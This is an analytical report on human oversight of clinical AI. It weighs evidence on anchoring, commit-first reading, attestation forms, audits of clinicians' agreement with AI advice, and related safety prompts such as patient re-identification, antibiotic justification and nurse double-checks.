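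Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but the commit-first readers felt that the AI slowed them down. They rated it useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% among concurrent readers. The difference in ratings could be due to chance in a group this small, but it is plausible, because advice that comes after readers have decided either repeats their answer or makes them reconsider it.

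Evidence from human patients is less direct. Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, reviewed seven studies from 2010 to 2022 of software that marks possible nodules on lung CT scans. Radiologists found more nodules with the software, whether they saw its marks after their own reading or during it. Showing the marks afterward added an average of 78 seconds per scan, with a confidence interval from 58 seconds saved to 213 added. Showing them during the reading saved an estimated 11 seconds, with an interval from about eight minutes saved to about eight minutes added. Each figure is based on a comparison with unaided reading in two or three studies with different scans and software, so the figures cannot show which order is better or faster.

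Some radiologists already prefer to decide first. An essay in Time, co-written by a member of a Duke University team, describes a tool that looks for swelling and small bleeds in the brain scans of Alzheimer's patients. It helped experts find subtle spots but also marked harmless blurs as disease. The team advises reading the scan carefully first and using the tool as a second opinion. That is reasonable for a tool prone to false alarms, because a reader who has already judged an area to be normal is somewhat less likely to be misled by a mark on it.

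### Anchoring on one's own view

The eight veterinary radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's answer revised only 70 of 10,560 decisions. Those 70 revisions amounted to about 5% of the decisions on which they had disagreed with the AI. Of these, 47 added a finding that the AI had flagged, and 18 removed one that it had not flagged.

The readers who committed to an answer first should have revised more often after seeing the AI's. The AI was right on 94% of findings and these readers on 90%, and they still disagreed on 11% at the end. When a reader and the AI disagree about whether a finding is present, exactly one of them is right, so only the AI must have been right on about 7.5% of all findings and only the reader on about 3.5%. The AI was therefore right in roughly two-thirds of the remaining disagreements. These figures are rounded, and "right" means agreeing with the majority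 of an earlier panel of radiologists.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished decision takes effort, much like returning to a task after an interruption. They also cite research in which people regretted reversing a decision more than sticking to it, even when the reversal improved the outcome.

In *Calibrating Reliance* (AAAI conference, 2026), Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini looked for the same reluctance in six experiments with more than 300 professionals, who read knee MRI scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings or endoscopy images. Each participant recorded a diagnosis and their confidence in it, saw advice from an AI that was typically right about 80% of the time, and then gave a final answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

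Cabitza and colleagues define misuse as abandoning a right answer after wrong advice, and disuse as keeping a wrong answer despite right advice. Disuse was the larger problem. After wrong advice, the odds of giving up a right answer were about a fifth of the odds of keeping it, whereas after right advice, the odds of keeping a wrong answer were about twice the odds of correcting it. Participants kept right answers more readily than wrong ones, so they were weighing the advice to some extent. Their accuracy rose by 3.5 points in the pooled results, although the abstract gives the gain as 2 points.

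*Calibrating Reliance* reports only 28% on its headline measure, appropriate reliance, but that figure makes clinicians look worse than they were. When the clinician and the AI are both right from the start, the case counts as appropriate only if the clinician's confidence rises, which is impossible if the clinician was already fully confident.

None of the six experiments had a group that saw the AI's answer first, so they cannot show that committing first caused the disuse. Some clinicians would presumably reject the same advice in either order. The results also varied. Radiologists adopted the AI's contrary view of a knee scan 13% of the time, while orthopaedic specialists adopted its view of a spinal X-ray 44% of the time.

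Physicians working from text seem more willing to revise. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), five junior specialists diagnosed 82 difficult endocrine cases, then diagnosed them again after reading an AI's analysis. They corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors. The AI ranked the right diagnosis first in only 57% of cases, so some of the remaining errors may not have come from unwillingness to revise. The dermatology physicians described earlier also corrected most of their wrong first answers when the AI was right.

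The kind of advice probably explains part of this. The veterinary AI gave a percentage and a red triangle, which a radiologist can only believe or disbelieve. A doctor can check an argument, which may also point to a finding the doctor overlooked.

It is also easier for clinicians to add a test to a plan than to admit that the diagnosis was wrong. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), physicians wrote management plans and then reviewed an AI's recommendations, and their adherence to guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. Their original plans fell short mostly by leaving out tests, treatments or safety checks, so the AI could help without contradicting them. The physicians left 22.1% of plans unchanged in primary care cases, which were familiar, but only 7.5% in specialist cases.

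Experience has a similar effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians, from recent trainees to consultant haematologists, each diagnosed five rare blood diseases alone and then again with an LLM's suggestions. The specialists did better alone, but the groups no longer differed significantly once they had the suggestions. With seven doctors in each group, the study could have missed a real difference, but the less experienced doctors evidently didn't stick to their first answers.

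### Is the first judgment a real one?

A recorded judgment protects independence only if the clinician has made one. The veterinary study gives some reason for doubt, because its form started every finding at "no" and every likelihood at 0%, and about three-quarters of the likelihoods stayed at 0%. Many of those zeros reflected real judgments, since only 7% of the findings were present. But a radiologist who had considered a finding and ruled it out left the same entry as one who had skipped it, so a hospital could not later use that entry alone as proof of review.

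The physicians in the randomised trial seem to have made a real attempt at the cases before seeing the AI's answer. Their first answers averaged 75%, close to the median of 74% for physicians using conventional resources in an earlier trial with the same cases. Six departed from the instructions, for example by pasting the case into the system without their own answers, but that is different from making up a judgment. However, these physicians were paid $100 or $199 for an hour's work, were told to put quality before quantity, and had a researcher on hand. A doctor on a busy ward who knows that the AI's answer will appear after the next click has less reason to try hard.

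Leaving the field blank would at least stop a default from being recorded as a decision, though a doctor can still type "chest pain, cause unclear" in a few seconds. A better check is to compare the accuracy of first entries with the same clinicians' accuracy before the AI was introduced. If the first entries are clearly worse, clinicians are probably treating them as a formality. The hospital also has to make sure that clinicians don't learn the AI's result before making their first entry, for instance from a worklist that puts the scans it flags as urgent at the top.

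Even a sincere first judgment offers no protection when the clinician and the AI make the same mistake, as in the invented heart failure case.

### Where the order matters

In the veterinary study, the order mattered most for non-urgent findings. When the AI flagged one, concurrent readers reported it 76% of the time and commit-first readers 65%. For critical findings the figures were 67% and 65%, perhaps because the radiologists examined those carefully whatever the AI suggested. The researchers had not planned this comparison. If the result holds up, asking for a first judgment on every finding would mostly affect the reporting of minor ones.

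A commit-first order might help most with findings the AI misses, because the clinician has to search the whole image before seeing what the AI flagged. The British breast-screening readers caught far fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed, which is consistent with this. The veterinary study offers little support, since its radiologists reported 7% of unflagged findings with concurrent reading and 8% with the commit-first order, a difference that could be due to chance.

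The only randomised comparison here favours showing a good AI's answer first when doctors are planning the next steps in a difficult case. A doctor who has little idea what is wrong has no valuable judgment to protect and may need a longer list of possibilities. The argument for deciding first is stronger when the clinician is competent at the task and the AI is unreliable or its error rate is unknown. It is also stronger in training, where a supervisor wants to see the trainee's own reasoning.

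The two direct comparisons also found different effects on how people engaged with the AI. Radiologists who committed to an answer first found the AI less useful and often spent little time on its estimates. Physicians who committed first liked the AI as much as those who saw its answer first, and even the 14 who asked it no further questions each changed at least one answer. This may be partly because the physicians' system showed them where its answers differed from theirs and required them to revise or keep each of their own, while the radiologists could simply move on to the next dog's case.

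A trial to test whether clinicians should decide first would need an AI that errs about as often as the real product. It would also need two groups of clinicians who decide first, one whose answers are shown to the AI and one whose answers are not. If only the second group did as well on next steps as physicians who saw the AI's answer first, the problem would be how the software responds to the clinician's answer. Hospitals could then have clinicians decide first without making the AI's advice worse, as long as the AI didn't see their answers.

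## When is an attestation of independent review useful?

An attestation of independent review is useful if the reviewer might really have disagreed with the AI and someone else can later check whether the review took place. A signature alone does not establish either condition. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) points out that a required signature or attestation documents a checkpoint but does not by itself show effective oversight.

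### What independence is worth

Suppose an AI reads 100 scans for one condition and gets 10 wrong. Dr A reads every scan without regard to the AI's answer and errs in 10% of cases. If her errors have nothing to do with the AI's, she will misread one of those 10 scans, so one AI error gets past her. Dr B reads the AI's answer first and accepts 60% of its wrong advice, so six errors get past him:

AI errors let through = AI errors × P(accept | AI wrong)

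Dr A: 10 × 0.10 = 1

Dr B: 10 × 0.60 = 6

Both doctors sign all 100 reports, and the signatures look the same, so a surgeon who receives a report cannot tell which kind of review it had. One error is the best case for Dr A. If hard scans mislead both her and the AI, and she misreads three of the 10, three errors get through.

Independent review can also introduce errors. Dr A also misreads 9 of the 90 scans that the AI got right, so she disagrees with it on 18 scans and is right about only half of them. If her answer always prevailed, the hospital would issue 10 wrong reports, as many as it would without the AI. With Dr B, it would issue six, assuming he accepts all the AI's correct advice. Dr A's review leads to fewer wrong reports than his only if each disagreement prompts a further step, such as a colleague's opinion or another test, and that step settles at least 14 of the 18 correctly.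 A hospital that asks for independent review therefore also needs a rule for resolving disagreements between the reviewer and the AI.

### Five forms of attestation

The table lists five forms, from weakest to strongest.

| Form | What it proves | What it leaves unproved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature on the whole note | A named clinician accepted the note | That they noticed which parts came from the AI |
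| Tick-box naming the AI output | The clinician had notice of the output they were meant to review | That they compared it with the patient's data |
| Written reason for accepting or rejecting the output | The record contains a claim that others can check | That the reason led to the decision and was not added afterwards |
| Judgment time-stamped before the AI's answer appears | The clinician entered an answer before the software displayed its own | That the entry was a serious attempt |
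| Review by a second person who has not seen the AI's answer | Someone judged the case without the AI's influence | That this person was right, or that anyone acted on a disagreement |

A signature on the whole note is weakest as evidence of independent review when AI wrote most of the note. Ambient scribes, for example, draft notes from the conversation between doctor and patient. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* warns that clinicians may have to answer for text they did not fully produce, and that omissions and changes of emphasis are hard to detect from the text alone. If the scribe leaves out a symptom, the draft still reads smoothly, and the doctor can notice the omission only by remembering the conversation or checking a recording.

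A tick-box at least lets later readers know that an AI was involved. But it is weak evidence of how carefully the clinician reviewed the output, because it takes one click whether they spent ten minutes on it or none.

A written reason is more informative if it is specific to the patient. "Agree with AI" adds nothing to a ticked box. In the shoulder case, the surgeon could have checked "joint in line on both views" against the films. Many systems would naturally ask for a reason only when the clinician overrides the AI, which makes agreeing quicker. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a documented reason for agreement as well. Even then, a clinician can paste in the AI's explanation.

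If a clinician records a time-stamped judgment before seeing the AI's output, the record can show whether they later changed their mind, which a reason written afterwards can't reliably do.

A second reader who hasn't seen the AI's answer can't anchor on it. If the first clinician's note repeats the AI's diagnosis, the second reader has to work from the patient's data without that note. The second reading protects the patient only if it comes before treatment. El Arab and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight from experts' scoring of AI outputs afterwards, which helps to validate a system but cannot protect the patient whose case is being scored.

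### What an attestation can do

An attestation can direct attention, create accountability, leave a trail for audit and assign responsibility. These purposes call for different designs.

A prompt directs attention only if it names something specific. "I have checked the AI's fracture reading against both views" sends the radiologist back to the films, whereas "I have reviewed this report" does not. But a prompt about the fracture also keeps attention on the fracture, and the problem in the shoulder case was a dislocation that the AI had not mentioned. A better prompt would also direct the radiologist to look for other findings.

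Accountability here means that clinicians expect to have to explain their decision to someone. That expectation might make them more careful, but whether signing has this effect is a question for experiments. The effect presumably depends on whether anyone ever asks for the explanation.

An audit requires a record of the clinician's own judgment, the AI's answer and the final decision. A system can store all three if clinicians record their judgment before they see the AI's answer. If it stores only a signature attesting to independent review, the hospital can do no more than count how many reviews were signed.

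Assigning responsibility is the only purpose an attestation can serve even if nobody reads anything, because the record still names a person to blame. *Beyond Automation* objects to allocating responsibility simply by "placing a human signature at the end of an algorithmic pathway". *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* separates clinicians' professional duties, such as verifying and documenting, from the organisation's duties to choose, configure, staff and supervise the system, and separates both from legal liability. A clinician's signature is evidence only about the clinician's duties, and it conceals the hospital's failure if the hospital gave the doctor two minutes to check a 20-page summary.

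It is also unclear how well attestations work for this last purpose. El Arab and colleagues reviewed 28 reports on AI in nursing and found none that evaluated accountability, or remedies for patients, after an AI-related error.

### Conditions for a useful attestation

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who name four conditions for effective human judgment: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and a practical ability to intervene. For an attestation to be useful, the reviewer also needs the patient's underlying data, and someone else must be able to check the record.

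Access to the data is easy to arrange in some tasks. El Arab and colleagues describe an AI phone system that gave patients instructions before a procedure and collected their answers. A registered nurse had to review and attest each of its 1,606 calls, and could read the transcripts. A discharge summary for a newborn leaving intensive care is much harder to check. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 64 Reddit threads in which nurses and other contributors discussed discharge or AI-written documents. Contributors described readiness for home as depending on the records, several professions, bedside observation and the family. A reviewer who has only the record can't confirm an AI's statement that the parents know how to give the baby's medicine. The threads are informal accounts, and none describes a discharge in which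 AI was used, so they help identify what a reviewer would need but not how often reviewers lack it.

Checking AI output takes time even when the AI is accurate. In a pilot of AI-drafted reports on patients with chronic diseases, *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) found an "accountability paradox" in which clinicians had to verify everything despite the AI's high accuracy, because they were professionally responsible for the reports. A doctor with that responsibility has to check every line, whether the AI gets 1% or 10% of them wrong. If a hospital has already counted that time as saved, its clinicians won't have time to check and can't truthfully attest that they did.

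Competence means being able to judge the case without the AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software, proposes that reviewers maintain this ability through scheduled practice without AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that clinicians should understand how the system fails and be able to continue safely when it is unavailable. In the shoulder case, the emergency physician had little experience of radiographs, so their attestation would hardly have amounted to a second opinion.

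*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) illustrates how hard it can be to disagree with an AI tool. An endocrinologist scans a patient's thyroid and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst, but the tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to an unnecessary and perhaps harmful procedure. To override it, the doctor has to document and justify forgoing a biopsy, reassure the patient, and risk liability for a delayed diagnosis if the AI turns out to be right. The doctor has the authority to disagree, but doing so brings work and legal risk that agreeing does not. We therefore learn little from an attestation that records agreement under those conditions.

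A reviewer can have authority without having the final say. In some of the accounts that Atiku and colleagues collected, shared oversight worked because staff could escalate a concern to someone who could act on it. A nurse who can't change a discharge decision can still give a useful attestation if raising a doubt will delay the discharge until a doctor has reviewed the case.

To make the record checkable, the hospital has to decide in advance what goes into it. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* says that institutions should specify who reviews, when, with what information and authority, and how the review is documented. The record should also preserve the data that the AI and the clinician had at the time. Otherwise, an auditor who opens the chart a month later may see a test result that neither of them had.

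Atiku and colleagues argue that falling short on one condition can be enough to defeat oversight, even if the others are met, and that the same task may be manageable for one reviewer and impossible for another. For example, links from an AI summary to its sources help only a reviewer who has time to open them.

### The Lancet Viewpoint

Others doubt that hospitals will meet such conditions. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026), a Viewpoint published in The Lancet in June, argues that human oversight of medical AI "functions more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". It gives three reasons: AI can amplify existing inequities on an unprecedented scale; a system that relies on a single, supposedly neutral reviewer misses harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups; and constraints at work prevent clinicians from seriously questioning the AI's output.

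The third reason is essentially that the conditions of time, access and authority are usually not met. A well-staffed hospital could try to meet them, but the Viewpoint points out that clinicians in many low-income and middle-income countries have extremely large numbers of patients and few diagnostic resources. It calls oversight that assumes a continuously available human "structurally unrealistic and possibly risk-enhancing" there. If attestation were compulsory in such a clinic, clinicians would mostly be attesting to reviews they could not have done.

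Even a perfect reviewer would not overcome the other two objections. Dr A could spend an hour on each scan and still not notice that the AI misses more disease in one group of patients, for the same reason that participants in the mental health experiments could not see bias in a single recommendation. But her first judgments could help an auditor. If she disagrees with the AI far more often about older women from one minority than about other patients, the hospital has a reason to investigate. The comparison won't reveal a bias she shares with the AI, because then the two will agree.

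The Viewpoint argues from social theory and from studies in which clinicians deferred to algorithms. This gives good reason to suspect that many reviews are empty, but a hospital can't learn from it whether its own are. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls the same problem "fictional human oversight" and recommends that organisations check for it by testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority to change an outcome.

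Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three remedies. The first is co-reasoning, in which the AI's output is one opinion among several in a clinical discussion. This fits well with independent review if the clinicians form their views before they see the output. If they see it first, they may all anchor on it, and a note that the whole team agreed will look more convincing than it should.

The second remedy is community-owned governance with the power to suspend a harmful system. This is needed because a clinician who refuses to attest rejects only one output, and the tool stays in use for other patients. A governing body needs evidence before it can act, and clinicians' well-recorded disagreements with the tool would be part of that evidence.

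The third is to move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports law professor W. Nicholson Price II's related argument that current oversight relies too much on individual clinicians. If hospitals bore more of the liability, they would have a stronger reason to provide review time, and the endocrinologist would have less to fear from overriding the AI. Attestations would then matter less for assigning blame but could still direct attention and support audits. However, clinicians with less at stake might check less carefully.

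### How a hospital can check its attestations

A hospital first needs to know how often the AI is wrong. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes silent deployment, in which the AI runs in the background and staff compare its outputs with what happened to the patients, while the treating clinicians see nothing. If the hospital also tests its clinicians without the AI, it can estimate how often independent reviewers ought to disagree with it. For a yes-or-no question, where *a* is the AI's error rate and *b* the clinician's:

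expected disagreement = *a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)

If both error rates are 10%, the formula gives the 18% that Dr A showed. Dr B disagrees in only 4% of cases, so the hospital should question his record. It should apply the formula to first judgments, because a clinician may have good reason to defer to the AI after reading its answer. The formula assumes that the clinician's errors are unrelated to the AI's. If both are wrong about the same three scans, the expected rate falls to 14%.

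A high rate of disagreement does not necessarily mean good oversight. A doctor who rejected the AI's answer at random in 18% of cases would match Dr A's rate but catch only about two of the 10 errors. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the same point about correction rates in general, and recommends combining them with reviews of individual cases. Auditors can also ask how often a disagreement changed the patient's care. If it never did, the reviewers probably lack authority.

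Time spent on the output is easy to log but hard to interpret. For the AI phone system, researchers used the times at which nurses signed successive reports to estimate that they spent 8.9 minutes per patient. The researchers excluded gaps of 40 minutes or more, presumably because a nurse would have been doing something else, and El Arab and colleagues note that nobody fully observed where each task began and ended. Such logs are more useful for detecting impossibly short reviews than for confirming careful ones. A doctor who signs a ten-page summary four seconds after opening it has not read it, but one who signs after ten minutes may have spent that time on something else.

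Logging whether the reviewer opened the source data is more informative than an attestation. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes tests in which reviewers of written briefs could look up the source of a figure. In all 20 reviews where the reviewer looked up a line exposing a wrong figure, the reviewer corrected it. In all 16 reviews that let an error through, the reviewer had never looked at such a line. A wrong number is obvious once one sees the right one, whereas a radiologist can study a film and still miss a dislocation. Opening the data is therefore necessary for a real review of an image but doesn't guarantee one.

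The same tests suggest that hospitals should be careful what they tell reviewers about an AI's accuracy. Reviewers looked something up in every review when the stated error rate was correct, but in only 11 of 40 reviews when the stated rate was 3% and the true rate was 30%.

Test cases with planted errors come closest to measuring P(accept | AI wrong) directly. Suppose a hospital gives each doctor ten cases with wrong AI advice and requires them to catch at least eight to pass. Dr B, who catches 40% of errors, would pass about 1% of the time, and Dr A, who catches 90%, would fail about 7% of the time. Ten cases are too few for finer distinctions, because a doctor who catches 80% would still fail about a third of the time. The hospital should also include cases with correct advice, so that a doctor who rejects everything doesn't get a perfect score. It must keep the planted errors out of real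 patients' records, where a colleague might act on one.

Doctors may do better on a test with planted errors than on the ward. *Counting the Bandages* cites evidence that such tests can overstate how many real errors reviewers detect. Real errors may be subtler, and they are usually rarer, which matters because people tend to miss things more often when they are rare.

An audit of agreements avoids this problem because it uses real cases. Someone who hasn't seen the AI's answer re-examines a random sample of the cases in which the clinician accepted it. At the rates in the example, 50 of Dr B's agreements would contain about three errors, and 50 of Dr A's would probably contain one or none. *Counting the Bandages* puts the number of error-free results that would justify dropping review altogether at roughly 3 divided by the highest acceptable error rate. A hospital that could tolerate errors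 in 1% of outputs would need to check about 300 outputs from the same kind of task and find no errors.

All these audits depend on agreement about what counts as an error. In a pilot for *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten annotators rated the same 50 clinical AI decisions, each already identified as the first error in its case. Their agreement on whether the decision contained an error at all was 0.28, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on whether it was unacceptable was 0.04. This statistic can be low when nearly all the items belong in one category, as they might in a set chosen for errors, but the figures are still a reason not to judge a clinician on one auditor's opinion. The best test cases are those that later events have settled, such as the shoulder radiographs.

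## Does having to sign make clinicians check?

No published study appears to have tested whether an attestation makes clinicians review AI advice more carefully. Such a study would give the same advice to clinicians who have to sign and clinicians who don't, and count how much of the wrong advice each group accepts. The available evidence comes from comparable requirements. Doctors who approve AI-drafted messages miss many of the errors in them. Clinicians placed fewer orders for the wrong patient when they had to re-enter the patient's identity, and prescribed fewer unnecessary antibiotics when a prompt asked them to write down a reason. But when a children's hospital required a second nurse to check most medicines, the check made no clear difference to errors.

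### Approving text drafted by AI

Some health systems now use an LLM to draft replies to the messages patients send their doctors through online portals. Biro and colleagues simulated this task in a 2025 study in npj Digital Medicine. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission.

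The doctors' overreliance rate was about 67%, the average share of wrong drafts they failed to correct. Only one doctor corrected all four. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the wrong drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 doctors missed each error. If 35% to 45% is the range across the four drafts, then 7 to 9 doctors sent each one unedited, and at least four others changed the text but left the error in. A hospital therefore can't treat an edit as proof that the doctor checked the facts.

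In a survey, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use, although more than a fifth of the drafts they saw were wrong. *Beyond Automation* warns that automation bias can turn a clinician into a "procedural confirmer of machine output", and these doctors seem to have come close to this role.

The simulation was small, and the doctors may have taken less care than usual because no real patient would read the replies. It apparently had no comparison group writing replies without AI, and doctors make mistakes in their own messages too. Since all the doctors worked under the same conditions, the results also can't show whether an explicit attestation would have helped. Researchers could test this by repeating the simulation and asking a random half of the doctors to attest to each reply. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in missed errors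 from 67% to 50%, they would need about 130 reviews of wrong drafts in each group. If each doctor reviewed four wrong drafts, that would take at least 33 doctors per group, and probably more, because a doctor who misses one error is likely to miss others.

Doctors seem warier of drafts in real use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live pilots few clinicians adopted the drafts, which nearly always needed editing. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts, according to their computer logs. Ignoring a draft avoids its errors, but doctors may reject drafts for being too long or sounding wrong, and neither result measures how many errors were in the drafts they did send.

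A doctor who reads only the draft cannot see some errors. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test in which GPT-4 identified 76% of the messages that someone else, such as a parent, had written from the portal accounts of patients aged 12 to 17. A reply that discusses a teenager's confidential care with a parent may be medically correct and well written. Requiring the doctor to attest to who wrote the message would at least direct them to the original.

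The evidence on clinical notes is more encouraging but less direct. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that write notes from speech, reports that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition mostly gets words wrong, and a wrong word often looks out of place. But omissions by an ambient scribe may be particularly hard to spot, according to the same paper.

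Published counts of the errors that remain in AI scribe notes after clinicians sign them are hard to find, as researchers have more often studied what clinicians change. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* analysed notes from 200 encounters and found that clinicians most often edited clinical facts, such as orders (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%), and edited language style much less often (7.2%). So at least some clinicians check the clinical content of the drafts. But the number of corrections depends on how many errors the draft contained as well as how closely the clinician looked, so a note may be unedited because it was accurate or because nobody read it.

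*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* provides weak evidence that accountability makes clinicians check more carefully. Clinicians whose notes faced more scrutiny from billing departments and lawyers reported working harder to correct errors and restore missing details. But their cases also involved more complex diagnostic reasoning, so they may have worked harder because their drafts were worse.

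### Re-entering a patient's identity

A doctor with several records open can easily order a drug for the wrong patient. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) tested two ways of preventing this in a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians and about 900,000 ordering sessions. Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes the two designs. One group saw the patient's name, gender and age when they opened the order screen and had to click once to confirm them. The other group faced a hard stop, a prompt that blocked the order screen until they typed in the patient's initials, gender and age.

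Compared with no prompt, the click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16% (odds ratio 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.98), and re-entry reduced them by 40% (0.60, 0.50 to 0.71). The intervals don't overlap, so the difference between the designs is unlikely to be due to chance. This is the closest thing to a trial of a tick-box against a more demanding attestation. Re-entry probably worked better because clinicians can click by reflex but have to think about who the patient is to type the initials.

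Adelman and colleagues measured wrong-patient orders indirectly, by counting the times a clinician placed an order, promptly cancelled it and placed it again for a different patient. In an earlier check of 223 such events, 170 were real wrong-patient orders. The method cannot detect wrong-patient orders that nobody noticed, which are the most likely to cause harm. The prompts may well prevent both noticed and unnoticed errors, but the trial does not show that they do.

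Smaller projects had similar results. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports that near misses fell by 35% over eight weeks after an emergency department introduced re-entry, and cites another study that found a short-term reduction of 30%. Eight weeks may be too short to show whether typing the details eventually becomes as automatic as clicking was.

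Some of these errors may be preventable without asking anyone to confirm anything. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covered more than 2.5 million orders and found fewer wrong-patient errors when the patient's photograph appeared at the top of the record. The researchers did not assign photographs at random, so patients with and without them may have differed in other ways. For AI advice, the equivalent would be to show the relevant radiograph or blood result beside the AI's conclusion, where the clinician can't easily miss it.

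Identity is unusually easy to check because the computer already has the right answer, and so does the clinician, who has merely opened the wrong record. A clinician who accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI has usually made an error of judgment, and software cannot check that judgment against a correct answer that nobody has yet. Re-entry therefore transfers best to the facts on which AI advice depends. A system could require a doctor to enter the patient's latest kidney result before accepting a suggested dose, and compare the entry with the record. In the invented heart failure case, having to enter the patient's change in weight since her last clinic visit would have made the doctor notice that her weight had not changed. The doctor would still have had to work out what that meant, and the software's designer would have had to know in advance to ask about weight.

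### Writing a reason for an antibiotic

Antibiotics do not help with colds, influenza or most cases of acute bronchitis, yet doctors often prescribe them. Persell, Friedberg and colleagues (2013), in *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, set out the protocol for a large trial of ways to discourage this. One of them, accountable justification, worked as follows:

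1. A clinician recorded a diagnosis such as bronchitis and ordered an antibiotic.
2. An alert appeared with a short summary of the guideline against it.
3. A clinician who still wanted to prescribe had to write a reason in their own words, with no ready-made options.
4. The reason went into the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. If the clinician left the box empty, the record would state: "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given."
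5. A clinician who cancelled the antibiotic did not have to write anything.

The trial ran for 18 months with 248 clinicians in 47 primary care practices. In practices with accountable justification, the rate of inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2%. It also fell in the control practices, from 24.1% to 13.1%, so the researchers credited the prompt with a further reduction of 7.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). Another group received emails comparing their prescribing with that of the best-performing clinicians. The emails produced a reduction of 5.2 points (1.6 to 6.9) beyond that in the control practices, without requiring clinicians to sign or explain anything.

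Persell and colleagues give three reasons why writing a justification might work. The alert shows clinicians what good practice is, the note lets colleagues see their decision, and the extra step makes not prescribing the easier choice. The trial tested all three together, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from accountability. It also measured what clinicians prescribed, not how carefully they thought. Some may have reconsidered the patient's illness, and others may just have wanted to avoid typing. A clinician could also, in principle, avoid the alert by recording a diagnosis that did not trigger it, such as pneumonia.

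Other results are mixed. A smaller pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, found no significant effect from any of the same methods on its main outcome. Prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% across all participants, which left little room for one method to do better than another. *Electronic Health Record Nudges and Health Care Quality and Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that prompts in electronic records improved only 4 of 12 measures of patient safety, plus another 2 in particular circumstances. Prompts that required a justification did better than those that suggested alternatives.

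The antibiotic prompt was designed to discourage a known choice. An AI attestation usually can't be designed this way, because a hospital does not know in advance whether a particular piece of AI advice is right. Asking for a reason only when clinicians reject the advice would probably reduce underreliance but increase overreliance, and asking only when they accept it would probably do the opposite. Asking in both cases avoids favouring either choice, but also removes the incentive that may have produced much of the trial's effect.

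A newer trial combines the method with a machine learning prediction. According to *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, a 2026 protocol, primary care clinicians will see a justification prompt when they write certain opioid prescriptions for a patient at elevated risk of overdose. The triggers include a first opioid prescription in a year, a high dose, and an opioid together with a benzodiazepine (a type of sedative).

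This will be useful evidence about whether such prompts make clinicians heed an AI's warning, but less useful for learning whether they check it. If the algorithm overestimates a patient's risk, a clinician who gives in to the prompt has over-relied on the AI, and a patient in severe pain may go untreated. A fall in opioid prescriptions could include both these cases and those in which the warning was right, so the researchers would have to analyze the algorithm's errors separately.

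### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before one of them gives it. The checks are supposed to be independent, so each nurse should read the chart and work out the dose without hearing the other's answer. Researchers call it a primed check when the first nurse gives the second the answer in advance, for example by saying "this should be 5 millilitres" and asking the second to confirm it.

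At a children's hospital in Sydney, trained observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses completed some form of double-check for 93.5% of the 3,563, which would look like high compliance to a manager who counted only completed checks. But the check was independent for only 36 doses (1.0%). For 92.5%, it was primed, meaning that one nurse gave the other information that could influence the check.

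These compulsory checks had no clear effect on errors. Nurses made about 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without one, and the adjusted odds ratio was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Although the policy explained independence at length and included a flow chart of each nurse's role, there were too few independent checks to analyse, so the study can't show whether they work.

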